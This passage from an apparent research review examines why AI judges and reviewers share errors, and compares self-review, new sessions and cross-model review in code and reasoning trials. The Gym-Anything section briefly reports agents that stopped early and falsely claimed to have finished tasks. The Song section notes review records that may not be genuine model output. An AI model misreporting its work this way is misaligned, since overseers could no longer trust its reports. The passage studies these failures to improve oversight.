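Question difficulty could explain some of this result, because the formula assumes that an independent model is equally likely to err on every question. Two unrelated models will therefore look similar if both struggle with the same hard questions. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

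Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on 400 pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose it 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs and their errors correlate at 0.56, the chance that one errs where the other did is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. With only two responses to choose from, when both err they pick the same wrong one, so each judge would miss about 60% of the other's errors.

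Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average correlation between the errors of six frontier judges, from 0.465 to 0.467. But Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of weaker open models, which may make errors on different pairs. Judges from different developers shared about as many errors as the three Gemini models in the group shared with one another.

Wrong reference labels could produce much of such a correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge otherwise errs independently on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then seem about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test provides little evidence about judges that are rarely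 wrong.

### Why similar models receive higher scores

Shared errors can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others by using its answers as the answer key, like the critic in the calculation. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own and none for right answers to questions it had got wrong. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and understated that of stronger ones. The scoring only compared chosen options, so writing style and knowledge of which model wrote an answer could not have affected it.

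Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges read written answers. They had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the options, and nine judges without an answer key marked each answer right or wrong. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

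More accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge and also deserve higher scores. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation between similarity and score to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for every judge. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but say they have not shown that similarity causes higher scores. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

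The name may overstate the favouritism in the data. A judge that re-solves each question without favouring any model will produce the same correlation. Some of the preference for models from the same family reported in other studies could also arise this way, particularly in studies that had no answer key or fixed error to control for it.

### Errors that a model repeats

When a model checks its own answer, it uses the same knowledge and tendencies that produced the answer. The two runs can still differ because models choose words partly at random. The second run can therefore catch an error that appears only occasionally, but not one that the model makes every time.

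In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors became much rarer.

The researchers then used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, to compare ways of detecting the two kinds of error. The table gives the range across four models and two question sets.

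| Detection method | Occasional errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Measuring disagreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal errors that are the same every time. Asking the model directly still helps somewhat, but it is least reliable on errors that another attempt would also miss.

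Bradley found an extreme case in GPT-4o. He asked it nine reading questions without the passages that contained the answers, repeating each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Errors on numerical estimates are also persistent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, and collected about 350 answers per model to each. They measured errors in powers of ten and separated each error into three parts:

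error = *μ* + *c* + *u*.

Here *μ* is the model's average error over all questions, *c* is the extra error it makes on a particular question every time, and *u* varies from one answer to the next. If *A* is the variance of *c* between questions and *B* is the average variance of *u*, the expected squared error of an average of *N* answers is

*μ*² + *A* + *B*/*N*.

Averaging more answers reduces only the last term. For the typical model, *A* made up 90.6% of the total variance, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by just 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been centred on the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When several copies of a model discussed their estimates, the estimates moved closer together, but the repeated error barely changed. Models that revised their estimates alone improved by the same small amount.

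Switching to a different model reduces shared errors more than resampling the same one, though how much depends on the measure. Errors on the estimates correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Tan and colleagues report much less overlap between models, with Llama-3.1-70B repeating the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

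The 9.6% is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had only three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues include questions that Llama got right, use free-text answers, and count a match only if Llama repeats the error consistently. Their 9.6% is closer to *a* × *b*, but it probably understates how often a single answer from Llama would match.

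### Models checking their own reasoning

Matching answers are only indirect evidence of how models behave as critics. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models find faulty steps in written reasoning about sound recordings. Six models produced 3,872 pieces of reasoning, divided into 23,497 steps, 41% of which were wrong. Two other models labelled the steps, and people checked a sample of the labels on which those two agreed and reviewed the ones on which they disagreed.

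Each of the six models also served as a critic. The researchers scored how well it flagged wrong steps without flagging right ones, then subtracted its score on the other models' reasoning from its score on its own. Four critics did worse on their own reasoning: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better. Scores dropped most for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics among the open models.

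Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same flawed assumptions affect a model when it writes and when it checks. Alternatively, capable models may make subtler mistakes that are harder for any critic to catch. The gap can't rule this out because it compares one critic on different texts. Comparing several critics on the same model's reasoning would show whether they all find its mistakes harder to catch.

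In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model developed in Qatar. Experts marked whether each answer was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a model from each of the four families then judged the same answers. Raad and colleagues report that the judges' F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms, were 1 to 3 points out of 100 lower on answers from their own family.

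The published scores don't show this drop for every judge. Under all three prompts in the study, Fanar did better on its own family's answers than on the others' average. Its safety filter also blocked many of the answers it was supposed to judge, so its scores cover a smaller set.

The comparison between ChatGPT and Grok is more convincing. Under every prompt, the Grok judge was more accurate than the ChatGPT judge on ChatGPT's answers, and the ChatGPT judge was more accurate on Grok's. Averaging over both models as judge and author, as in the check on patch ratings, cancels differences in the judges' skill and the difficulty of the answers. After averaging, the judges' accuracy is 2.0 to 2.6 points lower on their own family's answers. For the two pairs that include Gemini, it is between zero and about one point lower.

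These results are more about model families than strict self-critique. For example, GPT-4o-mini judged answers written by ChatGPT 5.1. The effects are also small compared with the overlap in multiple-choice errors, possibly because a judge can recognise a violation in an argument that it might have made itself.

### Missing knowledge or shared reasoning

Models can give the same wrong answer because they lack a fact or because they share a faulty reasoning habit, so agreement rates alone don't show which is the cause. Researchers can get better evidence by varying the knowledge a question requires, or by checking whether the error persists when the answer doesn't depend on knowledge.

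Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest Colombian law questions, which include examples of both causes. Three suggest missing information. Two of these were about a resolution whose text the models had not received, and the third depended on a court ruling issued after their training data ended. Two other questions suggest a habit in answering, because the right answer was "both" or "none" and the models tended to choose a specific option instead. These are the researchers' interpretations of individual questions, and nobody has tested whether supplying the documents would correct the errors.

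Some errors can't come from missing information about the question. Bradley removed the questions and asked GPT-4o to choose from the options alone. In one case, it still strongly preferred the wrong answer it had given before. In another, it chose a different answer, so not every repeated error comes from a preference among the options.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for signs that a model missing a fact tends to fail all the questions that depend on it. Independent answers from one model showed no such pattern. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond general ability was a preference for certain answer letters, which remained when Ali rotated the options. The letter preference came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The lack of a pattern within a model is weak evidence against knowledge gaps, because a test may contain few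 questions that need the same fact.

On the estimation questions, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This shared pattern explained only 17% of the variance in the typical model's repeated errors, and it could be a reasonable way to guess when the answer is uncertain. Fortuna and Bertalanič say the remaining overlap could come from similar training text, the way the questions were built, or errors in the answer key, although they found too few suspect answers for the key to be the main cause.

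Tan and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 for occasional errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of only 0.63 for self-consistent errors. The activations therefore seem to contain some relevant information that the model doesn't use when judging its answers, but less of it when the error is self-consistent. The probe might also have learned which questions tend to be difficult, so these results don't prove that the activations encode the right answer.

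The human rights results are better explained by shared standards than by missing knowledge. Reminding the ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini judges of principles such as dignity and non-discrimination changed their scores by less than one point. Raad and colleagues think the models may already have learned these principles. Many of the violations came from arguments that efficiency, security or consent justified an exception, and a judge can accept such an argument even if it can state the human rights article at issue.

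In the audio study, about 76% of the wrong steps were mistakes about what was in the recording, such as a misheard word or a sound that wasn't there, and only 9% were faults of logic. A critic that mishears the same sound twice is making an error of perception, not of knowledge or logic. Zhao and colleagues labelled each error by type but didn't report how much worse critics did on their own reasoning than on others' for each type, so it's unclear whether the drop comes from hearing or reasoning.

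The most informative test of a critic that reviews text would follow individual errors that the writer made naturally. Researchers would ask the critic to solve the task without seeing the answer, ask it separately for the fact the task depends on, and then repeat the review with a document that contains the fact. Only an error caused by missing knowledge should disappear once the critic has the document. Small models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of natural errors when researchers moved them to the user's turn, but that test can't distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from other errors.

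## Trials of a new session or a different model as the reviewer

A developer can change the reviewer without knowing why it missed an error, either by starting a new session with the same model or by using a different model. In the trials so far, a new session has made little measurable difference to a single review. A different model has sometimes caught many more errors, but it has also sometimes broken working code. The reviewers that helped most were also the more capable ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using a different model rather than a more capable one.

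### What each change can remove

In a new session, the reviewer no longer sees the conversation and reasoning that produced the work, and the work appears in the user's message instead of the assistant's turn. This should remove any self-attribution bias that depends on where the work appears. But the model's knowledge, reasoning habits and writing style stay the same, so it can still recognise its own text, find the wording familiar, or repeat the mistake that caused the error.

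A different model helps as a reviewer only where its knowledge, style or habits differ from those of the model that wrote the text, and models from different developers share many errors. Switching models also changes how capable the reviewer is.

| Possible cause of a missed error | Same model, new session | Different model, new session |
|---|---|---|
| The work's place in the conversation | Removed | Removed |
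| Recognising one's own text | Remains | Removed, unless the reviewer mistakes the text for its own |
| Familiar wording | Remains | Weaker if the two models write differently |
| Missing knowledge | Remains | Removed if the reviewer knows the fact |
| Faulty reasoning habits | Remain | Weaker if the reviewer's habits differ |

A new session can also affect a review for reasons unrelated to bias. *Cross-Context Review* puts a typical review at about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and the conversation that produced the work at more than 50,000. It cites evidence that models become less accurate as their input grows, so a shorter input alone could improve the review. But a reviewer that doesn't see the original request can't check whether the work does what the user asked.

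### How false acceptances limit an agent that tries again

Suppose an agent produces solutions until a verifier accepts one. As before, *p* is the share of the agent's solutions that are right, *T* is the true acceptance rate and *F* is the false acceptance rate. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a right solution with probability *pT* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. Otherwise it rejects the solution, with probability

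*r* = 1 − *pT* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

and the agent tries again. The chance of finishing with a right solution on the first attempt is *pT*, on the second *r* × *pT*, on the third *r*² × *pT*, and so on. Adding these up gives

*pT*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *pT* / (1 − *r*) = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

This is the precision of a single round of review, so one round is enough to estimate what repeated attempts could achieve. The table uses *p* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.9. For three attempts, it assumes the agent submits its last solution if the verifier rejects all three.

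| False acceptance rate | Accuracy with unlimited attempts | Accuracy with at most three attempts | Average attempts if unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.6 |

Halving the false acceptance rate raises accuracy by 11 points. With unlimited attempts, accuracy depends only on the ratio of *F* to *T*. A much stricter reviewer with *T* = 0.45 and *F* = 0.125 would also reach an accuracy of 0.84, but the agent would need about three attempts on average instead of 1.6. An overly strict reviewer mainly slows the agent down, as long as it is equally strict with right and wrong solutions.

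The derivation assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every problem. Suppose it solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average is still 0.6, but with *F* = 0.25 the final accuracy is 0.79, not 0.84. On the hard problems, the verifier checks more wrong solutions, so it has more chances to accept one. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, further attempts can't help, and they end only when the verifier wrongly accepts one or the attempts run out.

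### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of reviewer: the model that wrote the solution, other models in its family, and models from other families. They used 37 openly available models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 16 were base models, trained only to predict text, and 21 had received further training. The researchers counted base models as separate families.

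The nine sets of tasks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two levels of school mathematics, commonsense questions, and factual questions in science and other subjects. Each verifier received the problem and an answer described as a student's. It reasoned step by step, then marked the answer correct or incorrect. A model checking its own answer also saw it in the user's message, with no sign of who wrote it. Comparing the settings therefore shows what a different model adds when the review already takes place in a new session, without the original conversation.

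| Verifier | Gain in accuracy from verification | False acceptance rate in models that solve more problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Smallest | Higher |
| Same family | Slightly larger | Higher |
| Other families | Largest | Slightly lower |

Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they gained no more than weaker models from checking their own answers. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-verification was close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their answers while solving, which may have left few errors that the same model could find in a separate check.

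The comparison between settings is also confounded because the verifiers reviewed different solutions in each. A strong model checking itself reviews only a strong solver's work, while the cross-family average includes solutions by much weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. With *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.25, verification adds 24 points for a solver that is right 60% of the time but only 7 points for one right 90% of the time. Strong models' remaining errors may also be harder for any verifier to catch, which would raise the false acceptance rate without any bias.

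To examine the effect of similarity more directly, Lu and colleagues took 12 of the models and measured how similar each pair's solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from cross-family verification fell as similarity rose.

The researchers then repeated the analysis, this time measuring similarity as the probability that each verifier assigned to each solver's text, minus the average for that solver across all verifiers. This adjustment compares verifiers on the same solver, so a solver with unusually subtle errors cannot produce the pattern by itself. False acceptances still rose with similarity, and the cross-family gain still fell. However, a verifier that assigns high probability to most text might also accept most answers, so the result could partly reflect differences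 between verifiers.

Training the Qwen models to reason raised the false acceptance rate and lowered the gain when they checked their own answers, but it increased the gain when they checked answers from other model families. The cross-family improvement is good evidence that training made the models better verifiers. The decline in self-verification is harder to interpret, because the same training also made the models better solvers, by 35.4% on average for Qwen3. They made fewer errors, and those that remained were probably harder to catch.

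Verification helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and less on questions that depend on recalling facts. For factual work, giving the reviewer access to documents may therefore help more than switching models, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

### A new session for the same model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reanalyzed data from Song's March paper, *Cross-Context Review*, and found no significant difference between a single review in a new session and one in the original conversation. The March paper had originally claimed a clear advantage for new sessions, but a corrected version reaches the same conclusion as the reanalysis.

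Both papers use 30 Korean texts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contains five planted errors, 150 in total. One error, for example, makes a program that counts business days exclude Sundays but not Saturdays. According to the study's logs, Opus also planted the errors.

In the March experiment, Opus reviewed each text under four conditions. It worked in the original conversation, made a second pass in that conversation, started a new session with the original request, or started a new session with only the text. A program matched its findings to the planted errors. Precision here is the share of findings that match a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and

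F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| New session, text and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

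The new session ranked first only in run 1, where it led by 11.5 points. The first version of the March paper tested only that run and wrongly stated that the same ranking held in all three. Over all the usable runs, the new session's lead over a single review in the original conversation is 1.5 points (*p* = 0.26).

That result depends on one run that Song excluded after auditing the records. In run 3 of the original-conversation reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not be the model's unedited output. With that run included, the new session's lead would be 4.1 points and statistically significant.

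The other records of Opus's reviews are also uncertain. The session that managed the experiment copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the model's raw output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes these records as unverified. Song is the only author of both papers, and neither has gone through formal peer review, although a reader's public review of the October paper led to additions. Publishing the audit and narrowing the claims makes the revised results more credible, but the raw output is still missing.

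Even with perfect records, the 1.5 points would not measure the effect of a new session alone, because only the reviewer in the original conversation could see the request. When a reviewer in a new session was given the request, it scored 23.8%, lower than the original conversation's 27.1%. These two reviewers had similar information about the task, so there is no sign that removing the conversation helped by itself. However, Song did not test this difference for significance, and the prompts were also worded differently.

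Language is another possible explanation. Opus mostly reviewed in Korean in the original conversation and in English in new sessions. The program that matched the findings compared them with descriptions in Korean, so it may have given English reviews too little credit. Opus may also have reviewed better in English, because models often have more training data in English. The two effects could cancel out or hide a real difference in either direction.

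The claim that a new session does better than a second review in the original conversation is better supported. The new session scored 28.6% and the second review 21.7%, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the prompt for the second review included an instruction to focus on parts Opus had not mentioned before. If Opus followed it and left out errors it had already found, its score would fall even if it had not become a worse reviewer. The two conditions also scored the same in run 3.

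Some developers also hide the writer's reasoning from the reviewer. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduces 200 long tasks in which agents operate ordinary software. Agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished, so the researchers added an auditor that examined all the screenshots and told the agent what was missing. They withheld the agent's written reasoning because they found that it biased the auditor.

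The auditor raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 11.5% to 14.0%, or five more tasks out of 200. It may have helped only by making the agent continue. When Aggarwal and colleagues used agents to set up the software, they recovered many omissions by telling an agent to reread its instructions and complete anything it had skipped. The 200-task test did not include that control, so the five extra tasks are not evidence that an independent review was necessary.

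Code-review products also withhold context from reviewers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that its writing and reviewing agents work best when they share no context beforehand. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a system whose final check sees the code changes but not the first reviewer's exploration. The system scored up to 2.17 times as high as a general coding agent using the same model, but that comparison covers the whole system, including its specialised tools. Neither result shows how much hiding context helps on its own.

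### Adding a reviewer from another developer

The October study also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same 30 texts. Each worked in new sessions, with and without the original request. The table includes Opus's two new-session conditions for comparison.

| Reviewer in a new session | F1 with the request | F1 with the text only |
|---|---|---|
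| Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the texts | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

None of the three differed significantly from Opus reviewing the text alone. Of the three, GPT-5.4 scored highest and Flash lowest, and the gap between them was wider than the gap between Opus in a new session and Opus in the original conversation. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters more than whether the reviewer is independent, but Song notes that the difference between GPT-5.4 and Flash would not be significant after correction for multiple tests.

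The reviewers ranked differently on code and tutorials, which the averages don't show. When the reviewers saw only the text, Opus scored 40.7% on code and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On tutorials, Opus scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%. All six conditions with a different model scored higher on tutorials than any of the four with Opus. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to choose a reviewer for code based on its performance on prose.

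Overlap between reviews gives more direct evidence about blind spots. It is the number of errors found by both reviews divided by the number found by at least one. Two Opus reviews in new sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average. An Opus review in a new session overlapped with one in the original conversation by 59.9%, so changing the session had no clear effect on which errors Opus found. The overlap fell to 46.1% between Opus and GPT-5.4, and to 36.5% between Opus and Flash. Some of the drop for Flash could be because it found fewer errors overall.

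Song then asked what a developer gains from two reviews. In the first run, Opus found 56 of the 150 planted errors from the text alone, and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Opus also found. Together they found 85 (56 + 64 − 35). If their chances of finding each error had been independent, they would have found about 96. Their misses overlap more than independence would predict, partly because some errors are hard for both.

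| Pair of reviews, text only | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Opus, 30 texts | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Opus and GPT-5.4, 30 texts | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, 29 texts | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Opus and GPT-5.4, the same 29 texts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The mixed pair's total was 14 points higher than that of two Opus reviews (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0), but only 4.1 points higher than that of two GPT-5.4 reviews (−2.1 to 10.3). Most of the improvement over two Opus reviews could therefore come from replacing one Opus review with a review from a better model, rather than from combining two different models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by 1.3 points.

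The 56.7% is also the highest result for a mixed pair. Opus's three new-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the run with 56. Depending on which runs were combined, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

Planted errors may not show how Opus handles its own mistakes. Opus needs at least rough knowledge of the correct version to plant an error, so this test probably includes few of the knowledge gaps that cause natural errors. The matching program can also credit a finding just for citing the right line, and it counts real but unplanted errors as false alarms. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read local files. None of its findings mention the answer file, but Song has no record of which folder it could access.

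Song checked the result on errors that models had made themselves, using published data on 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, 649 of which contained errors. Each model had reviewed its own responses under two different prompts, and Claude 3 Opus had reviewed them too. Combining a self-review with Claude's review found 0.5 points more than combining the two self-reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

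That small average combines two opposite results. Adding Claude increased the number of errors caught in GPT-4's responses and reduced the number caught in Llama's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4 and fell for Llama, so Claude may have been stricter than GPT-4 and more lenient than Llama, rather than better at finding errors that the writer could not detect. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the check is weak evidence about current reviewers.

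A different model also has gaps in its own knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the three outside reviewers (9.4%) to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature connected with the writer's model did not exist. An agent that accepted such a complaint could remove correct material. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

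### Claude and GPT reviewing each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, and returned either the original program or a corrected version. It could not run any code, and hidden tests determined whether the final program was right.

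| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Self-review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 12.9 points, and review by Claude raised it by 18.1 points. Self-review made no overall difference to Claude's pass rate, while review by GPT-5.5 lowered it by 8.6 points. All three changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These totals depend on how many drafts each reviewer fixed and how many it broke.

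| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally can't find their own errors. Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's ten failures. The loss came from GPT-5.5 breaking 13 programs that already worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with one that used a different data structure, and introduced an error.

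GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's right drafts but 7% of its own. This gap may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than favouritism. GPT-5.5 had just solved every problem behind its own right drafts, while at least 23 of Claude's 106 right drafts were for problems that GPT-5.5 had failed. A reviewer that can't solve a problem is more likely to misjudge a correct solution to it, whoever wrote the solution.

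Some of the fixes may not have involved finding an error. The reviewer had to return a complete program, so it could ignore the draft and solve the problem again. Asking GPT-5.5 for a second solution without showing it the first would show how many of its 21 fixes came from another attempt. In at least one case, Claude fixed GPT-5.5's program by removing formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading it. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many failures had this cause.

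Using the stronger writer alone was the cheapest way to get accurate code from this pair. Claude alone passed 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with a review by Claude passed 89.7% at about $0.44 each. The reviewers couldn't run tests and the problems were self-contained, so the costs and benefits could differ for an agent working on a large software project.

### Separating independence from ability

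In the code trial, Claude was the better reviewer of both GPT-5.5's drafts and its own. The trial would therefore seem to favour a different reviewer if a developer looked only at GPT-5.5's drafts, and self-review if they looked only at Claude's. Claude was also the better programmer, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from this difference in ability.

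Averaging over both models as writer and reviewer, as in the check on patch ratings, is a partial correction because it cancels constant differences in writing and reviewing ability. Self-review produced 98 + 106 = 204 correct programs, and review by the other model produced 104 + 96 = 200. The difference of 1.7 points in favour of self-review is far too small to show an advantage with one trial of each combination. The comparison does show that Claude's success as a reviewer of GPT-5.5 is not in itself evidence for independence.

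The correction works only if a better reviewer raises every writer's pass rate by the same amount, which is unlikely here. Claude could improve GPT-5.5's pass rate by up to 28.4 points, but no reviewer could improve Claude's by more than 8.6. Two models with similar pass rates would provide a fairer test.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that the reviewer's ability mattered in the same way with other models. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 competition mathematics problems. At least one solution was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one for only 41.9%. A verifier from another model family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points when it was stronger than the writer and reduced it by 2.3 points when it was weaker. Those changes are only three problems gained and two lost, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the code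 trial.

A better design would use several writers and reviewers from different families, including pairs with similar accuracy on the tasks. Every reviewer would judge the same natural errors, so that no reviewer received an easier set. Researchers could then estimate

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = *w* + *v* + *s* × (same model) + *f* × (same family) + error.

The term *w* accounts for how hard each writer's errors are to detect, and *v* for how lenient each reviewer is. "Same model" is 1 when the reviewer wrote the answer, "same family" is 1 when another model from its family did, and each is 0 otherwise. A positive *s* would mean that a reviewer accepts more of its own errors than expected from its general leniency and the difficulty of the errors. A second analysis, of right answers, would show whether an outside reviewer has a lower false acceptance rate only because it rejects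 more answers overall.

Lu and colleagues compiled a table of solvers and verifiers that is large enough for this kind of analysis, but they averaged the results by setting instead. *Variation in Verification* examines problem difficulty, the writer's ability and the verifier's ability separately, although Lu and colleagues note that it does not examine model families.

To estimate the effect of a new session, each reviewer, including those from other model families, would need to judge the same work once with the writer's conversation and once without it, seeing the original request both times. Song calls for a design that varies the writer, reviewer and conversation independently. The existing data cannot show whether a new session and a different model work better together, because every outside reviewer in the October study worked in a new session.
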